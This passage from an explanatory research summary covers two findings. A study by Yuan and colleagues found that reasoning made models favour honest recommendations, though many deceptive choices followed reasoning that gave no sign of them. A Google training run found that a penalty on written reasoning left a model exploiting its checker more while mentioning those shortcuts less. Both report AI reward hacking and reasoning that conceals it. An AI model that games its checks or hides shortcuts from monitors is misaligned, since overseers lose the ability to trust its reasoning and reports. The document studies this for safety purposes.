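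Models favoured the honest option about 80 percent of the time when they answered immediately. Reasoning made them favour it more, and longer reasoning generally had a larger effect. People, by contrast, tend to become less honest when they have time to think.

The arguments in the reasoning don't fully explain this. Yuan and colleagues removed any statement of the decision from the reasoning and had another model predict the choice from the remaining text. That model identified about 97 percent of the honest choices but only about 53 percent of the deceptive ones, so nearly half of the deceptive choices followed reasoning that gave no clear sign of them. Rewording the dilemma, sampling a new answer or adding noise to the activations often turned deceptive choices into honest ones, but rarely the reverse. The researchers suggest that honest answers occupy a larger and more stable region of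 the model's activation space, so almost any extended reasoning tends to end there.

In these dilemmas, the models chose whether to recommend honesty to someone else, and most people would approve of an assistant that does. So a model that simulates what people approve of could show the same effect as one that cares about the truth. Most of the models also had no special training in reasoning, so the experiment provides little evidence about RLVR.

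### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Developers can use a model's written reasoning to detect when it is exploiting its checker, but this stops working if the reasoning itself affects the reward. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any product, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

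The model learned to mention its shortcuts less often. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the report's figures. Words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent by the end. If both measures count the same shortcuts, unmentioned ones became about four times as common.

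In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. Google takes this as evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run, even though nobody had taught it to conceal anything.
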